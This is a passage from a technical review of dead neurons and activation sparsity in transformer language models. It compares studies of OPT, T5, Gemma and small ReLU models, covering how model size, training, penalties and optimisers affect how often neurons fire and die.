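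The curves would also test the explanation for the trend with size. Dividing every firing rate by three has the same effect on e^(−pN) as dividing N by three. If rarer firing fully explained the trend, the larger model's curve would have the same shape as the smaller model's, shifted towards larger samples. If larger models had more dead neurons, their curves would level off at higher values.

*Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* measures the share of silent neurons in a six-layer model, both in single sequences of 512 tokens and in batches of 16 sequences. In the fifth layer, the share drops from 49.3% to 13.9% with sixteen times as much text, so most of the neurons that seemed dead were only firing rarely. In the first layer, it barely changes, from 87.8% to 86.7%. Few neurons there fire at rates between about one in 500 and one in 8,000 tokens,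 which makes it less likely that a large group fires at rates just below that range. But both samples are tiny, and this model's layers may not behave like OPT's.

A single large run can also give the local slope of its curve if it records how often each neuron fires. On independent tokens, increasing N by 1% should lower the count of apparently dead neurons by about 1% of the number that fired exactly once. If 57 neurons fired exactly once, as expected in the smaller invented model, the count should fall by about half a neuron. In real text, it is safer to count the documents in which a neuron fires than the tokens, so that a burst of firing in one document counts once.

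All the OPT models use the same tokenizer, so they can process identical samples for such curves. The dead neurons of OPT-66B are all in its first 32 layers, so the other half of the model need not run. Dravid and colleagues have already run about 10 million tokens, half as many as Voita and colleagues used, through OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters.

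## Do transformers activate a smaller share of their neurons as they grow?

Counting dead neurons takes millions of tokens, and few researchers have done it for several sizes of one model. Activation sparsity is easier to measure because it varies little from one batch of text to the next, and there is better evidence on how it relates to model size. The two most careful studies seem to disagree, since one found that larger T5 models activate a smaller share of their neurons and the other found that size makes hardly any difference.

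### Deeper and wider T5 models are sparser

Li and colleagues trained T5 models on C4, a large collection of web text, and tracked the share of neurons with a non-zero output in every MLP. T5 has an encoder, which processes the input text, and a decoder, which produces the output. It is trained to fill in stretches of text missing from the input. T5-Base, their main example, has 220 million parameters, 12 encoder layers, 12 decoder layers, and 3,072 ReLU neurons per MLP.

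Before training, about half the neurons fire on a typical token, because random weights give roughly as many positive as negative pre-activations. By the end of training, an average of 2.7% fired across all 24 layers, or about 83 neurons per MLP. The share ranged from 1.1% to 12.0% depending on the layer, and the first few and last few layers tended to have larger shares than those in between. The shares were almost the same on text from outside the training set.

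Li and colleagues plotted the pre-activations in BERT, an older Google language model. The values centre on zero at the start of training, but their mean soon falls below zero, so ReLU sets more and more of them to zero. The researchers suspect that the optimisation process causes the decline in active neurons, since image models trained on random images or random labels also became sparse.

Standard T5 sizes differ in several ways at once, so the researchers also trained versions that differ in only one. Adding layers made the models, in their words, "arguably" sparser. Many middle layers of a 32-layer model had less than 1% of neurons firing, while every layer of the shallower models had more than 1%. Widening the MLPs while keeping the residual stream the same length lowered the percentage of neurons firing but raised the number. If an MLP grew from 3,072 to 6,144 neurons and the number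 firing rose from 83 to 120, the percentage would fall from 2.7% to 2.0%.

Image models show a similar tendency. When Li and colleagues widened ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the share of non-zero outputs fell in all but the last layer. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) reports that an image transformer with 24 MLPs tended to be sparser than one with 12, although the two also differ in design.

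### No dead neurons in the first layer of T5-Base

Li and colleagues checked whether the same few neurons account for that 2.7% by recording how often each neuron in the first encoder layer of a pretrained T5-Base fired on their sample of 409,600 tokens.

A few neurons fired about half the time, but 93.5% of the layer's neurons fired on less than 10% of tokens. Since 99% fired on more than 1%, at least 92.5% had firing rates between 1% and 10%. None was dead, and the rarest fired on about 0.001% of tokens. The layer is sparse because nearly all its neurons fire only occasionally.

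The early layers of the larger OPT models look very different because they have many dead neurons. But the T5 check covers only one layer of T5-Base, which has the same residual stream width and number of neurons per MLP as OPT-125M, the smallest OPT model. It is therefore more fairly compared with the small end of the OPT range, where dead neurons are scarcest.

Li and colleagues add that the other layers of T5-Base looked qualitatively similar, but they don't give counts. T5-11B would be a more informative test because it has 65,536 neurons per MLP and a residual stream of only 1,024 dimensions, a ratio of 64 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 in T5-Base. If extra width leaves neurons unused, unused neurons should be easy to find in T5-11B.

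### Measuring activity without exact zeros

In the ICML paper *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) trained language models to see what determines activation sparsity. The main series runs from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, with a ReLU and a SiLU version at each size. The models follow the design of Meta's Llama models, with gated MLPs.

Since counting zeros does not work for SiLU, Luo and colleagues count a neuron as inactive on a token if leaving it out would hardly matter. Their measure, CETT-PPL-1%, combines the "cumulative error of tail truncation" with perplexity, a standard score for how badly a model predicts text. It works as follows:

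1. For each token, compute the vector that each neuron adds to the MLP's output.
2. Pick a cut-off length, and mark every neuron whose vector is shorter than that as weak.
3. Add up the vectors of the weak neurons, and divide the length of this sum by the length of the MLP's whole output. The result is the CETT, the relative error from skipping the weak neurons.
4. Adjust the cut-off in each layer until all layers have the same CETT.
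5. Run the model on validation text without the weak neurons, and compare its perplexity with that of the complete model.
6. Raise or lower the shared CETT until perplexity is 1% higher than in the complete model. The active share is the share of neurons that still count as strong at that point.

With D for the set of weak neurons and nᵢ for the vector that neuron i adds, the quantity in step 3 is

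CETT = ‖Σ nᵢ over i in D‖ / ‖MLP(x)‖

Suppose an MLP has five neurons whose vectors are at right angles and have lengths 10, 3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0. The whole output has length √109.25, or about 10.45. Skipping the three smallest leaves out a vector of length 0.5, an error of 4.8%. Also skipping the neuron of length 3 would raise the error to 29%. If the search gives a shared CETT of 5%, two of the five neurons (40%) count as active, although four fire.

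Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so a 1% increase means the loss rises by about 0.01. This leaves the models' abilities almost intact. Averaged over all the models, scores fell by 0.16 points on commonsense tests and 0.30 points on reading comprehension. When perplexity was allowed to rise by 5%, reading comprehension fell by 2.21 points.

The choice of measure greatly affects the active share, even for ReLU models. In the 0.8-billion-parameter ReLU model, only 39 neurons counted as active by CETT-PPL-1% for every 100 with non-zero activations.

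### At a fixed shape, size hardly matters

The active share changes as a model sees more text, and it does so in opposite directions for the two activation functions. ReLU models become sparser with more training data, while SiLU models become slightly denser. Luo and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's training run, where D is the amount of text in billions of tokens:

- ReLU: A(D) = A₀ + exp(b − cD^α)
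- SiLU: A(D) = A₀ − c / D^α

Both curves level off at A₀, the active share that the model would reach with unlimited data. The table gives these limits.

| Parameters | ReLU, limit of active share | SiLU, limit of active share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 6.14% | 40.9% |
| 0.2 billion | 6.74% | 39.0% |
| 0.4 billion | 6.90% | 38.5% |
| 0.8 billion | 7.21% | 38.3% |
| 1.2 billion | 7.82% | 38.2% |
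| 2.4 billion | 6.48% | – |

As model size increases twelvefold, the limit rises by 1.7 percentage points for ReLU and falls by 2.7 points for SiLU. To test their findings, Luo and colleagues then trained a ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters on nearly 800 billion tokens. Its limit of 6.48% is within the range of the smaller models, so the small upward drift among the ReLU models did not continue.

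Smaller models approach their limits much sooner in training. At 100 billion training tokens, the fitted ReLU curves give an active share of about 6.7% for the 0.1-billion-parameter model, compared with 9.2% for the 1.2-billion model and 9.1% for the 2.4-billion model, so the two larger models were denser after the same amount of text. Luo and colleagues suggest that a larger MLP has many more ways to divide tasks among its neurons and needs more training to settle on one.

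A model's shape affected its share of active neurons about as much as its size did. Luo and colleagues trained nine versions of the 0.1-billion ReLU model with different width-to-depth ratios (the length of the residual stream divided by the number of layers). Up to a ratio of about 114, the limit of the active share rose linearly with the ratio; above that, it fluctuated around 8%. Narrow, deep models were therefore the sparsest, but at very low ratios training became unstable and the models predicted text markedly worse.

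The width-to-depth ratio rises from 64 in OPT-125M to 144 in OPT-66B, which should make the larger models' activations denser. Yet Voita and colleagues found that live neurons fire less often in the larger OPT models. If the result from the 0.1-billion-parameter model carries over to OPT, which has no gates and is up to several hundred times larger, the width-to-depth ratio cannot explain why the larger OPT models are sparser.

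### Why the two studies disagree

Li and colleagues enlarged their models by adding layers or neurons while holding everything else constant. Luo and colleagues widened the residual stream and the MLPs and added layers at the same time, keeping 2.5 neurons per dimension of the residual stream and a width-to-depth ratio between 48 and 56.

The two studies' results on depth are compatible. Adding layers while keeping the residual stream the same width lowers the width-to-depth ratio, and models with lower ratios were sparser in both studies. Only the T5 experiments show the effect of adding neurons at a fixed stream width, because Luo and colleagues keep the number of neurons per stream dimension constant throughout their main series.

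The studies also measure activation differently. The T5 study counts any neuron with a positive output as active, however small its effect, while CETT-PPL-1% excludes neurons whose effect is negligible. If mainly the share of weakly firing neurons shrinks as models grow, the share of non-zero outputs would fall with size while CETT-PPL-1% stayed level. Applying both measures to the same models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

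The amount of training data probably isn't the cause. In their standard setup, Li and colleagues trained T5 models of every size for 100,000 steps, with 256 examples of up to 626 tokens each per step, or at most 16 billion tokens in total. Luo and colleagues trained their largest model on about fifty times as much. But according to their curves, a short training run leaves the share of active neurons further above its limit in a large ReLU model than in a small one. That would make larger models look denser, whereas the larger T5 models were sparser.

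### Larger models, measured in 2025 and 2026

The models in both studies are small by current standards, apart from the largest T5 sizes. Szatkowski and colleagues tested Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. These models all have gated MLPs with smooth activations, so they measured how much sparsity each model could tolerate. For each token, they kept the neurons with the largest outputs, up to a chosen fraction of the total magnitude, and set the rest to zero. They looked for the highest sparsity at which the model kept at least 99% of its original accuracy, averaged over question-answering and reading tasks.

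This tolerance rises with size in Gemma 3, from 50.2% at 1 billion parameters through 58.6% and 69.5% to 74.1% at 27 billion. It rises less in Llama 3, from 44.4% at 1 billion to 51.9% at 8 billion. Training Gemma 3 to follow instructions made its rise steeper, from 50.0% at 1 billion to 84.1% at 27 billion.

The pattern in Qwen2.5 is less regular. The 3-billion-parameter model tolerated 71.2% sparsity, the 7-billion model 61.0%, the 14-billion model 71.7% and the 32-billion model 65.7%. The 14-billion and 32-billion models have the same stream length, but the larger one has 64 layers instead of 48 and twice as many neurons per MLP. Judging by the T5 results, both changes should have made it sparser, but it tolerated less sparsity. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute such fluctuations partly to the uneven growth of Qwen's depth and width.

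Tolerance to neuron removal is also only an indirect measure of how many neurons fire. An accurate large model may still perform well without neurons that were contributing something, so rising tolerance could reflect redundancy among active neurons as well as a growing number of nearly silent ones.

Among larger models, exact zeros can be counted only in those that use ReLU or a version of it. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured two models that use squared ReLU. In a 162-million-parameter model, the share of zeros started near 50% and soon settled at 82%. In Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H, 92.7% of values were zero on average, with at least 91.8% in each of 256 batches. The larger model is sparser, but it also has a different training history and a different architecture, which mixes attention with Mamba layers.

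The table lists these figures beside the exact-zero counts for T5-Base, the ReLU model in *Stochastic activations*, and OPT-6.7B (measured by Mirzadeh and colleagues).

| Model | Parameters | Activation | Neurons firing on a typical token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modded-NanoGPT | 0.16 billion | squared ReLU | 18% |
| T5-Base | 0.22 billion | ReLU | 2.7% |
| Model in *Stochastic activations* | 1.5 billion | ReLU | 5.2% |
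| OPT-6.7B | 6.7 billion | ReLU | 3% |
| Nemotron-H | 8 billion | squared ReLU | 7.3% |

The share of neurons that activate shows no visible trend with model size across families. The two smallest models differ from each other more than any of the other three differ from one another, so architecture and training evidently matter more than parameter count over this range.

### Why sparsity does not settle the dead fraction

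A layer's active share is the fraction of its neurons that are live times the average firing rate of those live neurons, so the active share alone doesn't determine either factor. If it falls from 3% to 1.5% as a model grows, every neuron may still be live but fire half as often, or half the neurons may have died while the others fire as before. A constant active share, as in the models of Luo and colleagues, doesn't show that the dead fraction is constant either. The active share could stay at 7% while the dead fraction rose from zero to 50% if the live neurons fired on 14% of tokens instead of 7%.

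As T5 models get wider, the number of active neurons rises but the percentage falls. The number is slightly more informative, because it would stay the same if all the added neurons were dead and the others fired as before. At least some of the added neurons therefore probably fire, but it is still unknown how many never fire.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) give an example of models that are equally sparse but have different shares of dead neurons. They trained five-layer language models on simple children's stories, with MLPs that keep only the K largest activations on each token and set the others to zero. This fixes the share of active neurons. One model has 8,192 neurons per MLP and keeps 8, and another has 16,384 and keeps 16, so in both, one neuron in 1,024 is active on each token.

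The dead fraction was 3.5% in the narrower model and 15.7% in the wider one, counting a neuron as dead if it fired on less than one in a million tokens of validation text. With more neurons dead, the wider model's live neurons fired slightly more often, on about 0.116% of tokens instead of 0.101%. Both dead fractions would presumably have been higher if Korznikov and colleagues had not restarted rarely firing neurons with new random weights every 1,000 training steps. These are tiny models with an artificial limit on activity, so the sizes of the fractions are weak evidence about OPT. The results show, however, that widening an MLP can raise the dead fraction without changing activation sparsity.

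In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), a stronger penalty on activations increased both sparsity and the number of dead neurons.

Luo and colleagues come closest to separating the two factors, because they also plotted how firing rates are distributed over the neurons of each model. On four kinds of training text, the distributions looked similar at every model size, both for all layers pooled and for the middle layer alone. In the first and last layers, the distributions varied with model size.

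OPT's dead neurons lie in a part of the network that includes the first layer, so an average over all layers could miss a change like the one Voita and colleagues found. Luo and colleagues explain why the active share hardly depends on size by assuming that neurons specialise in the same proportions in small and large models, and they allow for neurons that take on no function. Under that assumption the dead fraction would not grow with size, but they did not test it by counting dead neurons.

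## When in training do neurons stop firing, and can they be removed or revived?

Counts of dead neurons in finished models such as OPT-66B cannot show whether those neurons ever fired. Most of them probably did, since about half the neurons in an untrained ReLU model fire on a typical token. Finding out when neurons stop firing requires repeated counts during training.

Cody Wild and Jesper Anderson of Google Research did this in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024). Their main model has only six layers, but each MLP has 32,768 neurons, nearly as many as each MLP in OPT-66B. They trained it for 1 million steps on C4, the web text that Li and colleagues also used. The learning rate rose to 0.003 over the first 5,000 steps, then fell along a cosine curve.

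Wild and Anderson counted a neuron as used if it fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens, so a neuron that looks dead by their test may fire only rarely.

### The first layer loses most of its neurons

The table compares the first batch of training with the end. All figures are percentages of a layer's 32,768 neurons.

| Layer | Live in the first batch | Switched on during training | Switched off during training | Live at the end |
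|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0 | 0.05 | 83.8 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 93.2 | 1.7 | 15.6 | 79.3 |
| 3 | 90.9 | 2.6 | 22.5 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 89.0 | 4.3 | 20.2 | 73.1 |
| 5 | 88.2 | 8.5 | 10.6 | 86.1 |
| 6 | 87.5 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 95.6 |

In the first layer, about 27,000 neurons that fired at the start of training were silent at the end, while only about 16 that were silent at the start fired at the end. In the last layer, nearly all the neurons that were silent at the start became active. Across the model, the share of neurons that fired fell from 91% to 70%, and almost half of the neurons that ended up dead were in the first layer.

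Some neurons are already silent in the first batch. If token vectors pointed evenly in all directions, a neuron with random weights would almost never be silent on all 8,192 tokens, so the vectors must lean in some common direction even before training. A neuron pointing the opposite way then stays at zero. The share of such neurons grows from layer to layer, from 3.0% to 12.5%, and Wild and Anderson take this as a sign that even untrained layers shift the inputs of the MLPs above them. They put the neurons that start silent and never become active at about 5% of a layer, and suggest that better starting weights might make use of them, though they did not test any.

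### Few live neurons, firing often

The share of neurons that fire on a single token does not show what happened in the first layer. The last column of the next table is the first column divided by the third, which gives the average firing rate of the layer's live neurons.

| Layer | Firing on a typical token (%) | Live in a 512-token sequence (%) | Live in a batch (%) | Average firing rate of live neurons (%) |
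|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 12.2 | 13.3 | 31 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 71.7 | 79.3 | 9 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 58.8 | 71.0 | 10 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 54.2 | 73.0 | 9 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 50.7 | 86.1 | 3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 58.0 | 95.6 | 3 |

On a typical token, about 1,340 neurons fire in the first layer and 980 in the last. Those in the first layer come from a pool of only about 4,400 neurons, compared with 31,000 for the last layer. Of the first-layer neurons that fire at all in a sequence, a tenth fire on about 95% or more of its tokens. In the fifth layer, nine tenths of the neurons that fire in a sequence do so on fewer than 20 of its 512 tokens.

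Voita and colleagues found that OPT's live neurons fire most rarely in the layers with the most dead ones, but in the small model, the live neurons in the layer with the most dead ones fire far more often than those in any other layer. In both models, dead neurons are concentrated in the early layers and the last layers are almost fully live. But the cause of the dead neurons in the small model's first layer may differ from the cause in OPT-66B's early layers.

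Wild and Anderson hypothesize that layers differ in how they encode information. At one extreme, a layer could give every neuron a value on every token and carry information in the size of those values. At the other, it could use neurons as on/off switches and carry information in which ones are on. A switch carries less information than a continuous value, so a layer of switches needs more neurons, each firing rarely. Under this hypothesis, the first layer is closer to using continuous values and the last layers are closer to using switches. This is consistent with what happened during training. As the number of live neurons in the first layer fell, the remaining ones fired on more and more tokens, while live neurons in the other layers fired on fewer.

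### Deaths cluster in a short stretch of training

Few neurons switched off in the first 8,000 steps. Then the share of live neurons fell sharply in the first layer, while in the second and third layers it dipped and partly recovered. The counts had roughly settled by step 50,000 and changed little after about step 70,000 of the million-step run.

Neuron death is usually explained as an accident. An unusual batch of text produces a large weight update, which makes the neuron's pre-activation negative on all later inputs. Wild and Anderson argue that such accidents should happen at a steady pace, or at least rise and fall with the learning rate, but that the 8,000 quiet steps include the period when the learning rate was highest.

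The learning-rate part of this argument is weaker than it looks. If the cosine curve runs over the 995,000 steps after the warm-up, the learning rate at step t is

peak × ½ [1 + cos(π (t − 5,000) / 995,000)]

At step 50,000 the learning rate is still 99.5% of its peak. The neurons died while it was practically at its maximum, so their timing doesn't show that a high rate is harmless. The timing is a problem for the accident account for another reason, which is that the learning rate barely changed between step 5,000 and step 70,000, yet the deaths began and largely ended within that period. They may have ended simply because the vulnerable neurons ran out, but their late start is harder to explain.

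Dead neurons rarely come back because ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, so a small change in the neuron's weights doesn't change its output and the gradient is zero. The prediction error therefore can't update the weights of a neuron that is silent on every token, and the neuron can return only if the vectors reaching it change. This can happen even in the first layer because, as Wild and Anderson point out, the MLP there comes after an embedding and an attention part that both keep learning.

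*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) followed the 3,904 convolutional units of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and found that the number of inactive units rose suddenly early in training and that very few recovered. More units died at high learning rates and under stronger regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple). ResNet-18 differs greatly from a language model in size and purpose, but the early rise in inactive units and the rarity of recovery look the same in both.

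### Jumps, spikes and the choice of optimiser

A neuron that never fires on a batch of text, or even on 20 million tokens, might still fire on other inputs. Ren and Liu (2025), in *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity*, avoided this problem by training small ReLU transformers to predict the next character in five-character strings from a random source they designed. Only 3,125 strings are possible, or 15,625 tokens, so they could run all of them through the model and see whether each neuron ever fired.

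In the largest of these models, which had a 64-dimensional residual stream, nearly 10% of neurons stayed at zero on every possible input. These neurons are strictly unreachable, at least for strings of the length tested. Larger models also had a smaller share of neurons active at a time. An average string activated about 15% of the neurons in the largest model and over 40% in the smallest, which had an 8-dimensional stream. These models are far too small to count as language models, but they show that a transformer can end training with neurons that no input can activate, and that a trend with size can appear without rare text to explain it.

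The dead share in the largest toy model rose in jumps instead of climbing smoothly, and the jumps came at almost the same moments as loss spikes, when the prediction error shoots up and then returns to its earlier level. Smaller models had fewer spikes. Ren and Liu then changed the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates:

| Optimiser | Loss spikes | Dead neurons |
|---|---|---|
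| Adam, the default | yes | rise in jumps |
| AdamW | much as with Adam | much as with Adam |
| RMSprop | unstable training | larger share than with Adam |
| Adam with almost no momentum | more severe | share fluctuates more |
| Plain gradient descent with momentum | none | no increase |

Adam and similar optimizers scale each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been, while plain gradient descent does not. Ren and Liu conclude that this scaling is closely tied to neuron death. Their test cannot show that spikes kill neurons, since something else could cause both. Spikes can also occur without dying neurons, because they appeared even in models from which Ren and Liu had removed the MLPs.

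Wild and Anderson, Meta's OPT team, and Ren and Liu all used Adam or a close variant, so the comparison is at least relevant to all three.

### Wider, deeper, faster

Wild and Anderson repeated their experiment with 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 neurons per MLP. In wider models, a smaller share of neurons fired, both on a single token and over a batch. The single-token result matches what Li and colleagues saw in T5. The batch result is more relevant to dead neurons because it concerns neurons that stay silent for thousands of tokens. Wild and Anderson think a model may need a certain number of neurons to perform well, with each further neuron adding less.

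Depth had roughly the opposite effect. Among models of 6, 10 and 14 layers, all with 16,384 neurons per MLP, the deeper ones tended to use a larger share of their neurons over a batch, but the share used per token showed no clear trend. The added layers mostly behaved like the later layers of the six-layer model, but the seventh layer of the 14-layer model used as small a share of its neurons as a first layer does.

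Larger OPT models are both wider and deeper. If OPT behaved like these small models, added width would raise the dead fraction and added layers would lower it, so the rise with model size would come from width. The evidence for this is thin, because the small models cover only three widths and three depths, and one layer holds many of their dead neurons.

The learning rate gave a less orderly picture. The table shows the percentage of neurons live in a batch at the end of training.

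| Peak learning rate | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37.4 | 55.8 | 99.0 | 77.2 |
| 0.002 | 24.8 | 63.5 | 98.0 | 72.2 |
| 0.003 (standard) | 13.3 | 71.0 | 95.6 | 69.7 |
| 0.005 | 19.9 | 76.4 | 88.1 | 69.9 |

The share of live neurons in the first layer falls by almost two thirds as the learning rate triples, then rises slightly at the highest rate. In the third layer, the share rises with the learning rate throughout. A high learning rate therefore kills neurons in some layers but not all, although the lowest rate leaves the most neurons alive across the whole model.

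The recovery at a learning rate of 0.005 may be noise. When Wild and Anderson retrained the standard six-layer model for another experiment, 22.7% of first-layer neurons were live at the end instead of 13.3%. If the settings were the same, two runs can differ by nine points, which is more than the gap between the two highest learning rates. The lowest rate still stands out. The run with the fewest live first-layer neurons also performed best of the four. It used the standard rate of 0.003, which Wild and Anderson had chosen for its performance.

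### Removing silent neurons partway through

Wild and Anderson tested whether silent neurons can be switched off permanently. At step 50,000, with 95% of training left (90% according to the paper), they noted which neurons fired in the current batch and forced all the others, about 30% of the model's neurons, to output zero for the rest of the run. They found no statistical difference in accuracy between this model and one trained without the change. When they instead switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons, performance collapsed.

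The result is stronger than a count of silent neurons on the same batch, because accuracy was the same without the masked neurons, even though some would surely have fired on other text and others might have come back later in training. From this, Wild and Anderson distinguish two kinds of "dead" neuron: those that miss a whole batch in the first few thousand steps, which may well fire again, and those that do so by step 50,000, which the model has in effect stopped using.

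Losing rare detectors would barely change average accuracy, so this measure could miss the damage. The random mask is also a weak baseline, because most of the neurons it removes are live, including some of the first-layer neurons that fire on nearly every token. Masking the live neurons that fired least would have been a harder comparison.

Anyone training a ReLU model could remove the unused neurons after the early phase of training to save computation. In this model, the first MLP would shrink to a fraction of its width, while the last would keep almost all its neurons.

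### Starting with fewer neurons

By the same reasoning, a more ambitious way to save compute could be to count the neurons each layer ends up using, then train a new model with exactly those widths from the beginning. Wild and Anderson tried this, basing the widths on the second run of the standard model.

| Layer | Live in the first model (of 32,768) | Share | Live in the narrower model | Share of its reduced width |
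|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,455 | 22.7% | 1,364 | 18.2% |
| 2 | 24,807 | 75.7% | 18,529 | 74.6% |
| 3 | 22,743 | 69.4% | 16,079 | 70.6% |
| 4 | 24,478 | 74.7% | 19,455 | 79.4% |
| 5 | 27,926 | 85.2% | 24,171 | 86.5% |
| 6 | 32,200 | 98.2% | 31,730 | 98.5% |

The narrower model had about the same share of silent neurons in each layer as the wide model, and it performed substantially worse. Its first layer finished with 1,364 live neurons, compared with 7,455 in the wide model. This suggests that the number of live neurons in the wide model was not simply the number its task required, because the narrower model should then have used all of its neurons.

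Removing silent neurons at step 50,000 thus does no harm, but leaving them out from step 0 makes the model a good deal worse. Wild and Anderson suspect that only a certain fraction of a layer's random starting weights suits the features that the layer tends to learn, so a narrower layer starts with proportionally fewer usable neurons. Alternatively, the neurons that later fall silent may help early in training, while they still fire. Training the narrower model from the surviving neurons' own starting weights could distinguish these explanations. The model should do about as well as the wide one if the first is right, and fall short if the second is. Either way, the result casts some doubt on Voita and colleagues' idea that large models simply have neurons to spare.

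### Dead neurons under a penalty on activity

A paper by Edoardo Cetin, Stefano Peluchetti, Emilio Castillo and colleagues at Sakana AI and Nvidia, *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, from March 2026, approaches silent neurons from the side of computing cost. The aim was to make so few neurons fire that a graphics processor could skip most of an MLP's arithmetic. The models have gated MLPs with ReLU on the gate, so a neuron outputs exactly zero whenever its gate is negative. During training the researchers added a penalty to the quantity being minimised:

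total = prediction error + c × (average size of the neurons' outputs)

The average runs over all tokens, neurons and layers, and c sets how hard the penalty presses. This is known as an L1 penalty.

Without a penalty, 911 of the 5,632 neurons in an MLP of the 1.5-billion-parameter model fired on an average token. With c = 0.00002, the penalty strength that Cetin and colleagues recommend, 29 fired, and average accuracy over seven question-answering tests fell from 46.4% to 46.2%.

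They also tracked dead neurons at every training step, counting a neuron as dead if it never fired during that step. Each step covers 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or just over a million tokens, which is 128 times the batch in Wild and Anderson's counts and a twentieth of the OPT sample. At the recommended penalty strength, more than 30% of neurons were dead on average across the layers, and the share rose with every stronger penalty. Both the dead share and the sparsity settled after about 1,000 of the model's 30,000 steps.

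Cetin and colleagues plot the curve for training without the penalty but don't give a number, so it is less clear how many neurons would have died without it. The penalty must have caused at least part of the 30%. Each time a neuron fires, the penalty pushes its output down, and once the neuron is silent on all text, nothing in the training signal pushes it up again.

Unusually, these models grew by depth alone. All had MLPs of 5,632 neurons, and the number of layers rose from 8 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 38 in the 2-billion one. At the recommended penalty, the average number of neurons firing per token in each MLP fell from 39 to 24, or from 0.7% to 0.4% of its neurons. The total across the whole model still rose from about 300 to about 900 because there were more layers.

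Depth may not be the only cause of the fall, because the largest model also trained on four times as much text as the smallest (40 billion tokens against 10 billion), and Luo and colleagues found that ReLU models grow sparser as they see more text. The fall is also in activity per token, not in dead neurons. Wild and Anderson's small models remain the better evidence on how the dead fraction changes with depth, and they suggest that deeper models have fewer dead neurons.

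### Bringing neurons back

Cetin and colleagues tried two ways of keeping neurons alive under the penalty. One was to repair them as they died. After every training step they looked for neurons whose gates were negative on everything, and mixed a little random noise into the gate's weights:

new weights = 0.9 × old weights + 0.1 × noise

The noise has the same spread as the model's original random weights, a standard deviation of 0.02. A single repair changes little, but a neuron that stays silent gets another after the next step. After k repairs only 0.9^k of the old weights is left, while the noise that has built up has a spread of

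0.002 × √((1 − 0.81^k) / 0.19)

If the old weights were about as large as fresh ones, the old and new parts of the gate's weights are equal in size after 14 repairs. After that, the gate points mostly in a new random direction. Because these gates have no bias, only the direction determines which tokens make the gate positive. The neuron is likely to fire on some token eventually, and the repairs then stop.

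The other way was to withhold the penalty while the neurons were vulnerable to dying. The researchers trained for 5,000 steps without it, then raised it linearly over the next 5,000 to 15 times the recommended strength. The table gives the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Penalty strength c | Average test accuracy | Prediction error | Neurons firing per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
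| No penalty | 0 | 46.4% | 2.255 | 911 |
| Penalty from the start | 0.00002 | 46.2% | 2.297 | 29 |
| Penalty with repairs | 0.00002 | 46.6% | 2.298 | 29 |
| Late, stronger penalty | 0.0003 | 45.9% | 2.293 | 108 |

Both methods almost eliminated dead neurons. With the late penalty, however, the number of neurons firing rose through training and ended at 108, which left almost none of the speed gain. Raising the strength further led to unstable training and loss spikes. A penalty 15 times as strong killed hardly any neurons when it was introduced after the first 5,000 steps, so neurons seem to be at risk early in training.

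The repairs kept the speed and raised accuracy by 0.4 points over the plain penalty. That gain is small and may be due to chance, since Cetin and colleagues attributed a 0.2-point difference between two other designs to chance. The prediction error, a steadier measure than a handful of tests, stayed the same, as did the number of neurons firing on a token. The model now spread the same activity over all its neurons instead of two thirds of them. At this penalty, the dead neurons had therefore done the model almost no harm.

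### Preventing the loss in the first place

*Aurora* addresses dead neurons through the optimiser. It studies Muon, an increasingly popular alternative to Adam for training large models, and defines a dead neuron as one whose gradients and weight updates both stay very small throughout training. Under Muon, the size of a neuron's update depends on how large its gradient is relative to those of the other neurons in the layer. A neuron with a small gradient therefore gets a small update, learns little, and keeps getting small gradients.

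In the paper's own models, the neurons trained with Muon split into two groups, one with updates of about the expected size and one with updates near zero. After some instability at the start, the split hardly changed. A variant called U-NorMuon, which rescales each neuron's update to the same length, left no neurons with near-zero updates. The Aurora optimiser, which evens out the updates while staying closer to Muon's method, also prevented neurons from dying.

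As with the repairs, saving the neurons brought uneven rewards. The averages below are over eight tests, for models trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Model size | Muon | U-NorMuon | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | 45.6% | 45.8% | 46.4% |
| 1.1 billion parameters | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.2% |

U-NorMuon prevented neurons from dying but did slightly worse than Muon at the larger size. Most of Aurora's lead at that size comes from one general-knowledge test, MMLU, where it scored 38.8% and Muon scored 29.7%. Keeping every neuron active during training does not by itself make a better model of this size, and part of Aurora's advantage probably comes from other properties of its updates.

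When the researchers widened the MLPs of the 340-million-parameter model and changed nothing else, Aurora's performance lead over Muon grew with every increase. This is expected if Muon wastes more neurons in wider layers, as AdamW did in Wild and Anderson's models, but performance doesn't directly measure how many neurons are dead.

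## Do larger models have more neurons than their early layers need?

Widening an MLP tends to increase the share of its neurons that are dead, at least in the small models researchers have trained to test this. Voita and colleagues propose that the early layers of a large OPT model may have few patterns to represent for the number of neurons they contain, which would explain the dead neurons without any fault in training.

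### From simple patterns to idle neurons

Their argument runs as follows:

1. A layer represents a set of concepts by spreading them over its neurons.
2. Early layers mostly encode shallow, discrete patterns, such as which word is present.
3. There are not many of these patterns, and someone could in principle list them.
4. A layer with enough neurons can therefore have one for each pattern, which fires on that pattern and little else. The wider the layer, the easier this is.
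5. Later layers deal with fine shades of meaning and with reasoning. Concepts there far outnumber neurons, so most neurons have to serve several.

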